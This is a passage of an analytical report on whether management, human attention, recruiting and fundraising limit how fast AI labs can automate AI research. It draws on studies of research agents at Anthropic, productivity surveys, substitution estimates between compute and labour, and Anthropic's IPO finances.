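Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing faulty rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

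The agents failed mainly at deciding what was worth doing. They started with reasonable ideas that resembled the original authors', then dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different approach.

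These failures count against the claim that AI can already run the whole loop, but they do not show that human-facing skills are critical. Choosing a dataset and recognising a dead end depend on research taste. The agents' writing is closer to a human-facing weakness. One expert called a paper "dense and heavily hedged", and the other could not quickly tell which parts mattered. Poor writing would slow a lab whose managers had to approve the work, but it might matter much less to AI systems that could read the code and logs directly.

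The study is small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the core team disclosed that they are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The team repeated one of the two tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw many of the same failures, although that agent used up its model budget in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since, so the results are a better guide to which skills arrive late than to what AI can do now.

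Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged that the open-ended skills they tested may not be on the critical path. They do not know how much progress at leading companies depends on such work and how much on improving well-defined scores. If Clark is right that steady engineering accounts for most progress, a lab could tolerate agents that write poor conference papers. Otherwise, it would need people with good taste for longer, and those people would have to communicate with one another.

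### Management without people

Replacing employees with copies does not remove the need to divide up the work. If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds nothing, unlike a second car of the same model. Trammell argues that growth models usually miss the consequence, which is that a lab can use only as many researchers at once as it can usefully coordinate. The models assume that more researchers always bring faster progress, even if each addition helps less than the one before.

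He calls the means of coordinating them "parallelization technology". It includes tools that split a project into parts, assign them, and combine the results. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the ability to use them in parallel. In its simplest form,

E = min(R, P)

where *E* is effective research effort, *R* is the amount of research labour and other inputs available, and *P* is the most that current tools can put to use at once. Suppose a lab could run a million AI researchers but usefully coordinate only 50,000. Adding another million would achieve nothing, while better tools that raised the limit to 100,000 would double its effective effort.

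This limit could change how an intelligence explosion unfolds. If *P* grows at least as fast as *R*, coordination does not hold back the loop. If it grows more slowly than *R* but still faster than technology as a whole, progress explodes later and less sharply. If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell considers the outcome an open empirical question.

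Better coordination can't remove every delay, because some experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones. Extra compute lets a lab run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes an advance such as faster chips, which skill with people wouldn't help with.

The weak-to-strong experiment is a small example of the coordination problem. When all nine agents had the same starting point, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. They still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline, but they made much less progress than agents that each began with a different, deliberately vague direction. A fixed workflow also hurt progress, because it stopped agents from running a small test before committing to a large one. Sharing worked best when each agent had a local copy of everyone's findings and could browse them freely.

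These problems would be familiar to a human manager, since dividing up topics, avoiding pointless procedures and circulating results are ordinary parts of running a research group. With people, the manager also has to persuade a scientist to take the less promising topic and deal with the resentment if it fails. The researchers here managed by changing a prompt, which is not human-facing work.

Copies of an AI tend to share the same biases, which can slow their research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Human labs get some variety by hiring people with different backgrounds. Trammell expects that labs will eventually be able to train AI teams to be more varied than human ones, which would make variety a technical problem too. Until then, a human colleague who thinks differently may help an automated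 lab more than another thousand copies would.

Eth and Davidson also expected parallel AI workers to get in each other's way, but less than people do, because AI systems can duplicate themselves and share databases. To find out how much less, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools can raise that size. The test would not measure the time agents spend waiting for a person to answer them.

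## Do management and human attention hold back a partly automated lab?

AI agents at Anthropic spend most of their time waiting for people to answer them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's workforce, concludes that human attention is now the bottleneck for what its agents produce. In the partly automated lab it describes, people direct large numbers of agents and still choose most of the goals.

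The researchers work for Anthropic. According to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, they combined personnel records, logs of AI use, output figures for several jobs, staff surveys, Slack activity, calendars and interviewers' scorecards. They also interviewed 17 employees to help explain the numbers. Anthropic did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results. The company tripled in size within a year while its revenue rose sharply, which makes it hard to tell the effects of AI from those of growth.

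### Agents that wait for people

*The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees started and directed were working six hours for every hour employees worked across the company, and 19 hours for every hour in the research organisations. The researchers added up the hours of agents running side by side and assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week. If staff actually worked 60, the company-wide ratio would be 4 to 1. The count also left out agents that run without anyone directing them, so total agent hours were higher.

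Waiting for human input took up about 80% of the time in sessions that employees directed. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention," a quote that became the title of Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) article. If people answered instantly, a typical session might take a fifth as long. But Hochstein (2026) noted in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

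Human attention might hold back a partly automated lab. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent works on a task for 10 minutes, and a person then needs 10 minutes to check the result and set the next task. With two agents, the person is always busy and finishes a task every 10 minutes, while each agent waits half the time. With five agents, the person still finishes a task every 10 minutes, and each agent waits 80% of the time. The three extra agents don't increase output, and neither would making all five twice as fast. If the person needed only 5 minutes per task, the five agents would get through twice as many tasks.

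High idle time can therefore mean that staff are short of attention, or only that they start more agents than they need because starting one is easy. Tasks finished per hour of human attention would better measure how much people slow the work.

Some staff could not read everything the agents write. The researchers converted the agents' output into reading time at 250 words a minute and found that non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read it all. Hochstein lists the weekly hours by department: 12 in marketing and communications; 26 in legal, policy and trust; 43 in finance and accounting; and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week and comes to more than six million words per person. Much of that is probably working notes that nobody needs to read, so these figures are better seen as an upper limit on the time needed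 for checking than as an estimate of it.

Employees have responded by building ways to manage agents, which the study calls "meta-work". This includes writing instructions for teams of agents, having one agent review another's output, and setting up dashboards to monitor them. In a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, the share an automatic classifier labelled meta-work rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. Dominguez adds that employees had written 8,500 standing instructions for agents, up from a few hundred a year earlier.

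The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown so much. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a 16% rise even among technical staff who manage nobody. The researchers suggest that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which takes more conversation. This is some of the best evidence that work with people can grow while a lab automates its technical work. Still, meeting time grew much more slowly than output. Commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, so meeting time per commit fell by roughly three quarters. Commits are a poor measure of progress, but even if output only doubled, meeting time per unit of output would have fallen.

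### From writing code to reviewing it

Anthropic engineers who adopted coding agents produced more than colleagues who had not yet adopted them. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that the researchers followed 192 adopters and 74 non-adopters month by month, comparing each person with their own earlier output. Commits rose quickly after adoption. But the engineers chose when to adopt, and someone who starts using agents at the beginning of a busy project would produce more code anyway.

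To check the quality of the extra code, the researchers compared agent-written and hand-written code by the same person in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds at about the same rate within 90 days. This suggests that the extra code was usable, although code can also survive for 90 days because nobody has looked at it closely.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, a figure Anthropic said almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also warned that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

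Anthropic has responded by automating part of the review. A Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service. Some of the company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer clearly improves on human review alone. It could not safely have been the only check, because it would have missed the other two thirds.

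Evidence from other software developers also suggests that writing code is only part of the job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise in proportion either. Before releasing code, somebody has to review it, combine it with other people's work and decide whether it is worth shipping.

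We can't tell from the gap which of those steps is slow, and some of it may have nothing to do with bottlenecks. Developers may use AI to tidy code that users never see, or may put more into each release. An AI lab also differs from most software projects because a training improvement can help the next model without a public release. The comparison gives good reason to distrust coding activity as a measure of progress, but it is only weak evidence of how much work with people slows a lab.

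### The fourfold estimate and its critics

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams about how much AI was helping them. The median respondent reported that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

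Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised this figure as it appeared in the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's abilities and risks. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, complained that the card did not explain what "productivity uplift" meant, and distinguished several things it could mean:

- how much faster every employee would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing AI
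- how many times larger the staff would have to be
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what fraction of the work AI does

The differences are large. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half in meetings, reading and thinking. If AI makes the coding four times as fast and changes nothing else, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.6, yet the researcher could truthfully tell a pollster that AI had made their coding four times as productive. Redwood's low-confidence guess for the first meaning was about 1.55.

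Redwood also estimated what a fourfold speed-up of the whole staff would do to research:

P = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here *P* is the pace of AI research, *L* is the speed at which staff work and *C* is the compute available for experiments, all relative to a lab without AI help. With compute unchanged, making staff four times as fast would make research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up, so AI progress as a whole would be about 1.75 times as fast. By the same formula, making staff 1.55 times as fast would make research about 1.27 times as fast and overall progress about 1.18 times as fast.

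Redwood acknowledged that the exponents could be quite different. Its guess is also hard to compare directly with METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, because the guess applied to the models of spring 2026, while METR's estimate covered the autumn and only well-defined tasks. The poll is weak evidence for a fourfold speed-up of the research loop, because it relied on people's impressions and its question was about output on existing projects, from which we can infer little about the time spent choosing new ones.

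Redwood wanted Anthropic to survey employees who had thought carefully about the different meanings, or to let an outside group survey them. If staff reported a fourfold gain on their own tasks but only 1.5-fold once they included meetings and waiting for colleagues, the difference would also give a rough idea of how much time work with people takes.

### Why an agent has to wait

An agent can sit idle for several reasons that look the same in a log of waiting time. Suppose an agent finishes an experiment and asks whether to run a larger version. The researcher may be busy with another agent, which is a shortage of attention. The researcher may have time but not know whether the result is interesting enough to pursue, which is a shortage of judgment. The researcher may suspect a bug and so not trust the result. Or the larger experiment may need compute that belongs to another team, and the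 researcher has to persuade that team to give it up.

Only the last of these calls for a human-facing skill. More staff, or agents that need less checking, would relieve a shortage of attention. Better tests would help with trust, and better judgment would have to come from experienced researchers or better models. If a lab treated all four as a management problem and trained its staff in communication, its agents might wait just as long.

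How people divide work with coding agents suggests that judgment matters a lot. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, using a classifier to identify who made each decision. In the average session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

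People who understood the task got more out of the agent. A typical novice's instruction led to about five actions by Claude, while an expert's led to about 12. Novices' sessions ended in success confirmed by a test or other hard evidence 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or above. Most of the benefit came from moving beyond novice level, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most sessions. The researchers compared sessions of the same kind and the same estimated value, but they could not observe whether anyone used the results afterwards.

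Management skill may help too. Among the ten largest occupational groups, managers had the highest rate of confirmed success in sessions that produced code, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggested that experience of managing people may transfer to directing agents. It also suggested that managers may be more likely to tell the agent when they have got what they wanted, which the classifier counts as confirmation. The gap is small enough that either explanation could be right.

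### Managing people and supervising agents

Supervising agents resembles managing people, because both involve setting goals, dividing up work and deciding what to check. But this work is not human-facing, because an agent does not resent a dull assignment or resign. Supervising agents can still fill a manager's day, as managing people does.

The human-facing skill that matters most in a partly automated lab may be the agent's ability to get a busy person's attention and use it well. Anthropic's agents are poor at this. An engineer in the study compared them to small children who sound as alarmed about opening a juice box as about a cut finger. Hochstein connects this to a long-standing finding in automation research that machines make bad teammates when they have no model of what the people around them are doing. If an agent could tell which of its questions were urgent and phrase them so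 that a person could answer in seconds, the lab would get more done with the same number of people.

Some people management disappears as agents take over the work. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Jack Clark told *Reason* that experienced researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments and that Claude now handles that scaling. The loop therefore needs less people management per experiment, but it still needs some as long as researchers share compute and disagree about how to use it.

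For now, automation also creates management work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in any given month of 2026 than in 2025. One product design team, which had written short pieces of text for the company's website, automated that task and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Somebody had to plan that move and persuade the writers it was a good one.

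Anthropic introduced hackathons and shared programming lunches so that people who now work mainly with agents would keep interacting with one another (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a study of 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

Much of this management can happen in advance or wait. People wrote the 8,500 standing instructions once so that agents would not have to ask each time. A lab could reorganise its teams before a burst of rapid progress, and a hackathon can wait a month. Morale is harder to postpone if the burst lasts for years, since an unhappy researcher might leave with knowledge that the agents lack. Disputes over who gets the compute can't wait, because the experiments stop until somebody settles them.

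AI can already do some management. Agents at Anthropic schedule meetings, brief employees on people they are about to meet, and turn messages into to-do lists. Employees have also built agents that sort other agents' requests and review other agents' performance. These are mostly the clerical parts of managing people and the technical parts of supervising agents. Telling a team that AI has taken over its work is harder, and employees may not accept even a sound decision of that kind from an AI system.

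Managing people therefore looks like less of a bottleneck than attention or judgment. Teams need less management as they shrink, and a lab can do much of the rest in advance. The management most likely to be on the critical path is the small amount that is both necessary and urgent, such as deciding between two senior researchers who want the same computers this week.

### What automated reviewers could take over

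Automated review mainly saves human attention. In the invented example, a person who spends 10 minutes reviewing each finished task can handle six an hour. If an automated reviewer cleared nine tasks in ten and passed on only the doubtful one, the same person could oversee 60 an hour. Reading time and much of the meta-work would also shrink, since employees would need to build fewer tools to keep track of what agents do.

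How much human attention an automated reviewer saves depends on whether people trust it. A reviewer built from the same model as the agent that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes. The lab would then have to hand-check a sample of approved work large enough to find rare but serious errors. Reviewers with different training would help, as would tests that don't depend on a model's judgment.

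A requirement that people approve the work would limit how many tasks each person can oversee, however good the automated reviewer becomes. Suppose a person in the same lab must spend one minute signing off each task and 10 more minutes on the one in ten that is doubtful. Each task then takes two minutes on average, so the person can oversee only 30 an hour, half as many as without the sign-off. Even if a perfect automated reviewer removed the need for the extra 10 minutes, the person could oversee only 60 an hour. A lab could get past that limit only by letting people approve work in batches or by dropping the requirement for routine work.

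Approving work in batches makes each decision more important and leaves people with the decisions that take the most judgment. A manager who approves a month of an agent's research has to decide whether the whole direction was right, and checking for bugs can't settle that. If two managers disagree about the direction, they also have to reach an agreement. An automated reviewer can give them better evidence, but that evidence may not make either of them concede.

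### What hiring managers now look for

Anthropic's recent hiring is consistent with a shortage of judgment. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share fell from 27% to 9% among technical hires and from 21% to 14% among technical staff. Juniors still made up about a quarter of non-technical hires. Technical hiring kept growing overall, so the company wanted more experienced engineers rather than fewer engineers.

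Clark's explanation was that the "returns on intuition" are much greater than before. In an April 2026 survey that Park describes, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Managers may cite AI for decisions they would have made anyway, but junior vacancies fell fastest after December 2025, when a new model had made agents noticeably better at routine engineering.

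Hochstein points out that senior engineers start out as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experienced people. This may not matter to a lab that expects to automate judgment within a few years. But if judgment turns out to be hard to automate, the lab would have cut off its own supply of the people it most needs.

The researchers also used a classifier to analyze thousands of interviewers' scorecards from 2024 onwards. The share of technical interview scorecards that mentioned a candidate's use of AI tools rose from about 5% to about 15%. Comments on autonomy and judgment grew the most, while domain expertise made up less of the assessment. One hiring manager expected models to stay uneven in their abilities, so wanted staff who could move between fields. This fits the finding that people with a working knowledge of a subject direct agents almost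 as well as experts do. Neither autonomy nor judgment is a human-facing skill, though a senior engineer with both still has to work with colleagues.

Scorecards for non-technical candidates changed differently. Comments on AI tools rose from about 7% to 28%. Interviewers also wrote more about customer awareness and commitment to the company's mission, and less about carrying out tasks. Scorecards are an indirect measure, since interviewers may write about whatever the company recently told them to look for. Even so, they suggest that Anthropic wants technical staff who can decide what agents should do, and non-technical staff who understand the people outside the company it depends on.

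## Does an automated lab still have to recruit people and raise money?

An AI lab needs the cooperation of job candidates, investors, suppliers of chips and electricity, and governments. Automating research reduces its need for recruits, because it can copy a trained model instead of hiring more researchers. Automation may not reduce its need for investors, because somebody has to pay for the chips the copies run on.

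### What happens to hiring when a lab can copy its workers

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at leading labs doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. According to Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $600 an hour for someone working 2,000 hours a year. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong experiment cost about $22 an hour, although the researchers had picked a problem that suited the agents.

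As a lab runs more copies of its model, human staff make up less of its research labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote a lab's research labour as

L = H + A × K / c

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *K* is the compute available for running AI researchers, *A* is the efficiency of the lab's software, and *c* is the compute one AI researcher needs when *A* is 1. They assumed that each AI researcher can fully replace a human one. Suppose a lab has 2,000 human researchers and enough compute for 50,000 AI researchers. Doubling its human staff would raise its research labour by about 4%. Doubling the efficiency of its software would raise it by about 96%, and no candidate would have to accept an offer.

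*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) challenges the assumption that numbers can make up for ability. If they could, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who was lead author on OpenAI's first GPT papers. The alternative is to treat efficiency and capability separately. Greater efficiency lets a lab run more copies of an AI, much as population growth gives a country more workers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Extra copies won't finish a task that none of them can do, so the lab still has to recruit people for it.

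A lab may therefore need to recruit fewer people, but each may be harder to recruit. A lab that once wanted 500 engineers might want five people with exceptional judgment, and its rivals probably want the same five. Money may not be enough to attract or keep them. Anthropic's share offering lets employees sell their vested stock, which will make many of them millionaires (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). Some of them may then feel freer to leave.

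Those five people would delay the loop only if the lab did not already employ them, and a lab can do most of this hiring in advance. Companies that have doubled their staff every year have many people to choose from. Advance hiring fails when research takes an unexpected turn and the lab needs, for example, a specialist in an unfamiliar kind of chip. Once AI matches the best human researchers at every research task, the loop would no longer need such people.

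### Can AI do the recruiting?

Recruiters assess candidates and persuade the good ones to join. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested AI on interviewing, which is part of the assessment, with about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. A recruitment firm was filling 48 postings for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire based on those and a standardised test.

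*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, reports that the firm received 70,884 applications, the researchers randomised the 67,056 eligible ones, and the main comparison between AI and human interviewers covered 53,660.

Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans. Job starts were 18% higher, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after 30 days. These are relative gains, so an offer rate of 10% would become 11.2%. Professional recruiters had not predicted these gains. Applicants accepted offers at similar rates in both groups. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) added that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They linked the gains to the AI interviews' steadier structure, which still adapted to each applicant and drew out more of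 the information that recruiters needed.

AI interviews also made more work for recruiters, who took about twice as long to review them, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Technical glitches disrupted about 7% of the interviews. Yet nearly four in five applicants who had the choice picked the AI, possibly because it was more convenient.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can interview thousands of applicants for similar jobs, but much weaker evidence about the recruiting an automated lab would still need. Applicants for entry-level jobs usually have to convince the employer, while a lab has to convince a star researcher who already has other offers.

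Sought-after candidates may also refuse to talk to an AI interviewer. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, the researchers advertised four jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview. Only 1,108, about a quarter, completed it. Many of the others might have dropped out at any extra step, so the figure doesn't measure dislike of AI. A lab that wants five particular people can't tolerate that loss the way a company with thousands of applicants can.

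### Can research labour replace compute?

Whether an automated lab needs investors depends mostly on whether it needs more compute. If extra AI researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips, the lab can keep improving its models with little new money beyond its running costs. If they can't, the researchers will soon have more ideas than the lab has compute to test, and the lab will have to buy more compute.

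Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu combined research compute and labour in a standard formula:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is now the compute available for research, *L* is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which Redwood Research used to estimate how much research would speed up if staff worked faster.

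The table shows research effort, relative to its starting level, when a lab adds researchers but no compute. The calculation gives researchers and compute equal weight.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times as much | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double research effort, so a lab would have to raise more money for chips however good its AI researchers were. At σ = 2, it could go a long time without new chips.

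### Two estimates from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data covered 27 firm-years, where one firm-year is one company in one year. They reasoned that a company trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee when employees become more expensive relative to compute. The strength of that response reveals σ:

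ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

where *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. This gave an estimate of 2.58. In other words, when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, labs used about six times as much compute per employee. On this evidence, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

In a second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest models. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments the lab can run:

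E = x × K / T

where *T* is the compute the lab uses to train its main models and *x* reflects how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If research compute equals training compute, a lab can run one full-size experiment. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, it can run 1,000.

The estimate of σ was now −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions, so ten times as many researchers with the same number of experiments would achieve nothing extra.

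The two results differ because models grew so fast. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if compute could replace researchers. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages did. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't get by with fewer.

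The first version uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate drastically, which should not have happened if this version were correct. The second version depends heavily on the crude assumption that research compute is a third of training compute for every firm and year. Whitfill and Wu based this assumption on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, and it means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data.

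Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for that year, in which experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

The labour data are each company's total headcount, so they also include salespeople, recruiters and fundraisers. Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers made up a constant share of staff. If labs hired more salespeople to pay for larger training runs, some of the labour that seems to go with frontier experiments is the human-facing work of funding them.

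Most of their checks left the first estimate well above one, but calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

If the first estimate is right, a software intelligence explosion is possible on a fixed stock of chips, as long as research labour grows fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. The lab would need investors only to cover its running costs. If the second is right, an explosion on fixed compute would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have started an explosion by themselves. Under the second estimate, the lab would have to keep buying chips, so raising money could well be on the critical path.

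Better experiments could loosen that constraint. If AI researchers became much better than people at predicting a large model's behavior from tests on small ones, *x* would rise and the same chips would support more useful experiments. Research taste would then make the lab less dependent on investors, but only while *x* kept rising.

### When revenue pays for research

A lab might buy more chips with the money its AI earns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors of the economy, where advances in one sector make research in others more productive. In the model's technological feedback loop, better technology speeds up further research, and in its economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the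 fact that new ideas get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues explain how to calculate this. List the things that accumulate, such as better software and more compute, and measure how much a 1% increase in each one raises the pace at which every other grows. These numbers form a matrix, and growth accelerates if its dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than one. An invented example with only two things that accumulate looks like this:

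| | Rise in the pace of software progress | Rise in the pace of adding compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 1% more compute | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The dominant eigenvalue here is about 1.04, so growth accelerates. If better software brought in no extra money for compute, the 0.5% in the top row would become zero, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.7, and growth would slow down. In this example, progress accelerates only if customers and investors pay for better AI.

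Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation with numbers that matched trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. This result held despite bottlenecks as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough.

These models leave out the work of getting people to pay. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, assume that the rate of adding compute rises in proportion to output. In practice, customers choose whether to buy, lenders choose whether to lend, and a board decides how much of the money goes to research. The simulation is therefore useful for estimating how far money could sustain the loop, but it doesn't measure how hard the money would be to get.

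Output can also mean a single company's revenue. An AI company whose models improve can sell more and buy more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues say is obviously happening already. They expect larger economic loops to be slower. Software research can build on a new idea the same day, whereas the revenue loop depends on sales, chip orders and construction.

### How long could Anthropic run on the money it has?

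Anthropic sought money from investors in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. On this reading, the share offering was partly a request for money to automate research.

Anthropic's IPO raised $81 billion, the most in history, at $83 a share. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, which brought it roughly $79 billion before fees, and existing shareholders sold the rest. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

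Anthropic already had plenty of cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, after a private round that raised $65 billion in May. Its operations generated a net $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion.

Ortutay reports that leases and other signed contracts oblige Anthropic to pay $900 billion for compute and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion within a year. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $22 billion a year, so the coming year's commitments alone are about three times its recent rate. She expected Anthropic to use up its cash quickly if it couldn't raise more.

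Tully's cash figure and the proceeds of the offering add up to about $200 billion. If Anthropic earned nothing from customers, paid the $70 billion in the first year, and paid the other $830 billion evenly over the next five years, it would run out of money roughly 21 months after the offering. Salaries, which this estimate leaves out, would shorten that period, and revenue would lengthen it considerably. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier.

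Eth and Davidson thought that AI able to replace remote researchers could produce dramatically better systems within months. Anthropic could pay for several months of such research without persuading another investor, but to pay for the six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, it would have to sell a great deal or raise money again. Whether fundraising is on the critical path therefore depends on the speed of the loop as well as on σ, because a slow acceleration gives investors time to change their minds.

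Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, while the company still has to pay for its compute. A fast research loop could make this worse, because a lab that moved its chips from serving customers to running AI researchers would have less to sell. It would be spending its savings in the hope that the next model would be good enough to win customers back.

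Raising money in advance also protects a lab from a bad market. Anthropic sold its shares while investors worried about an AI bubble and the industry's huge financing needs, and Ortutay notes that several technology companies had recently withdrawn their own offerings. Borrowing had also become more expensive. A lab that ran short of money at such a time might have to slow its research even if its technical work was going well, and a better pitch might not be enough.

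### Suppliers and governments

Compute deals are among the easiest human-facing work to do in advance. Tully counted seven Anthropic infrastructure contracts, with partners including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, worth a total of $630 billion. About 70% of that is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. That is a heavy financial risk, but the lab has already done much of the negotiating for compute it will use years from now. Because Anthropic rents, the companies that run the data centres also do much of the work of finding land and electricity.

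A lab whose automated research speeds up quickly may need more compute than its existing contracts provide. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has committed to buy. If compute and labour are complements, a sudden jump in the number of AI researchers would make a lab want more chips immediately, and rivals with their own AI researchers might want them at the same time. An AI system could write to every supplier within minutes, but it couldn't make a factory produce more chips that month.

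New data centres also depend on governments. Ortutay reports that Texas and Georgia both offer incentives for data centres, yet in November 2026 both elected governors who had promised to stop new construction. An AI system could draft the industry's case to them, but a governor who won on that promise has strong reasons not to be persuaded.

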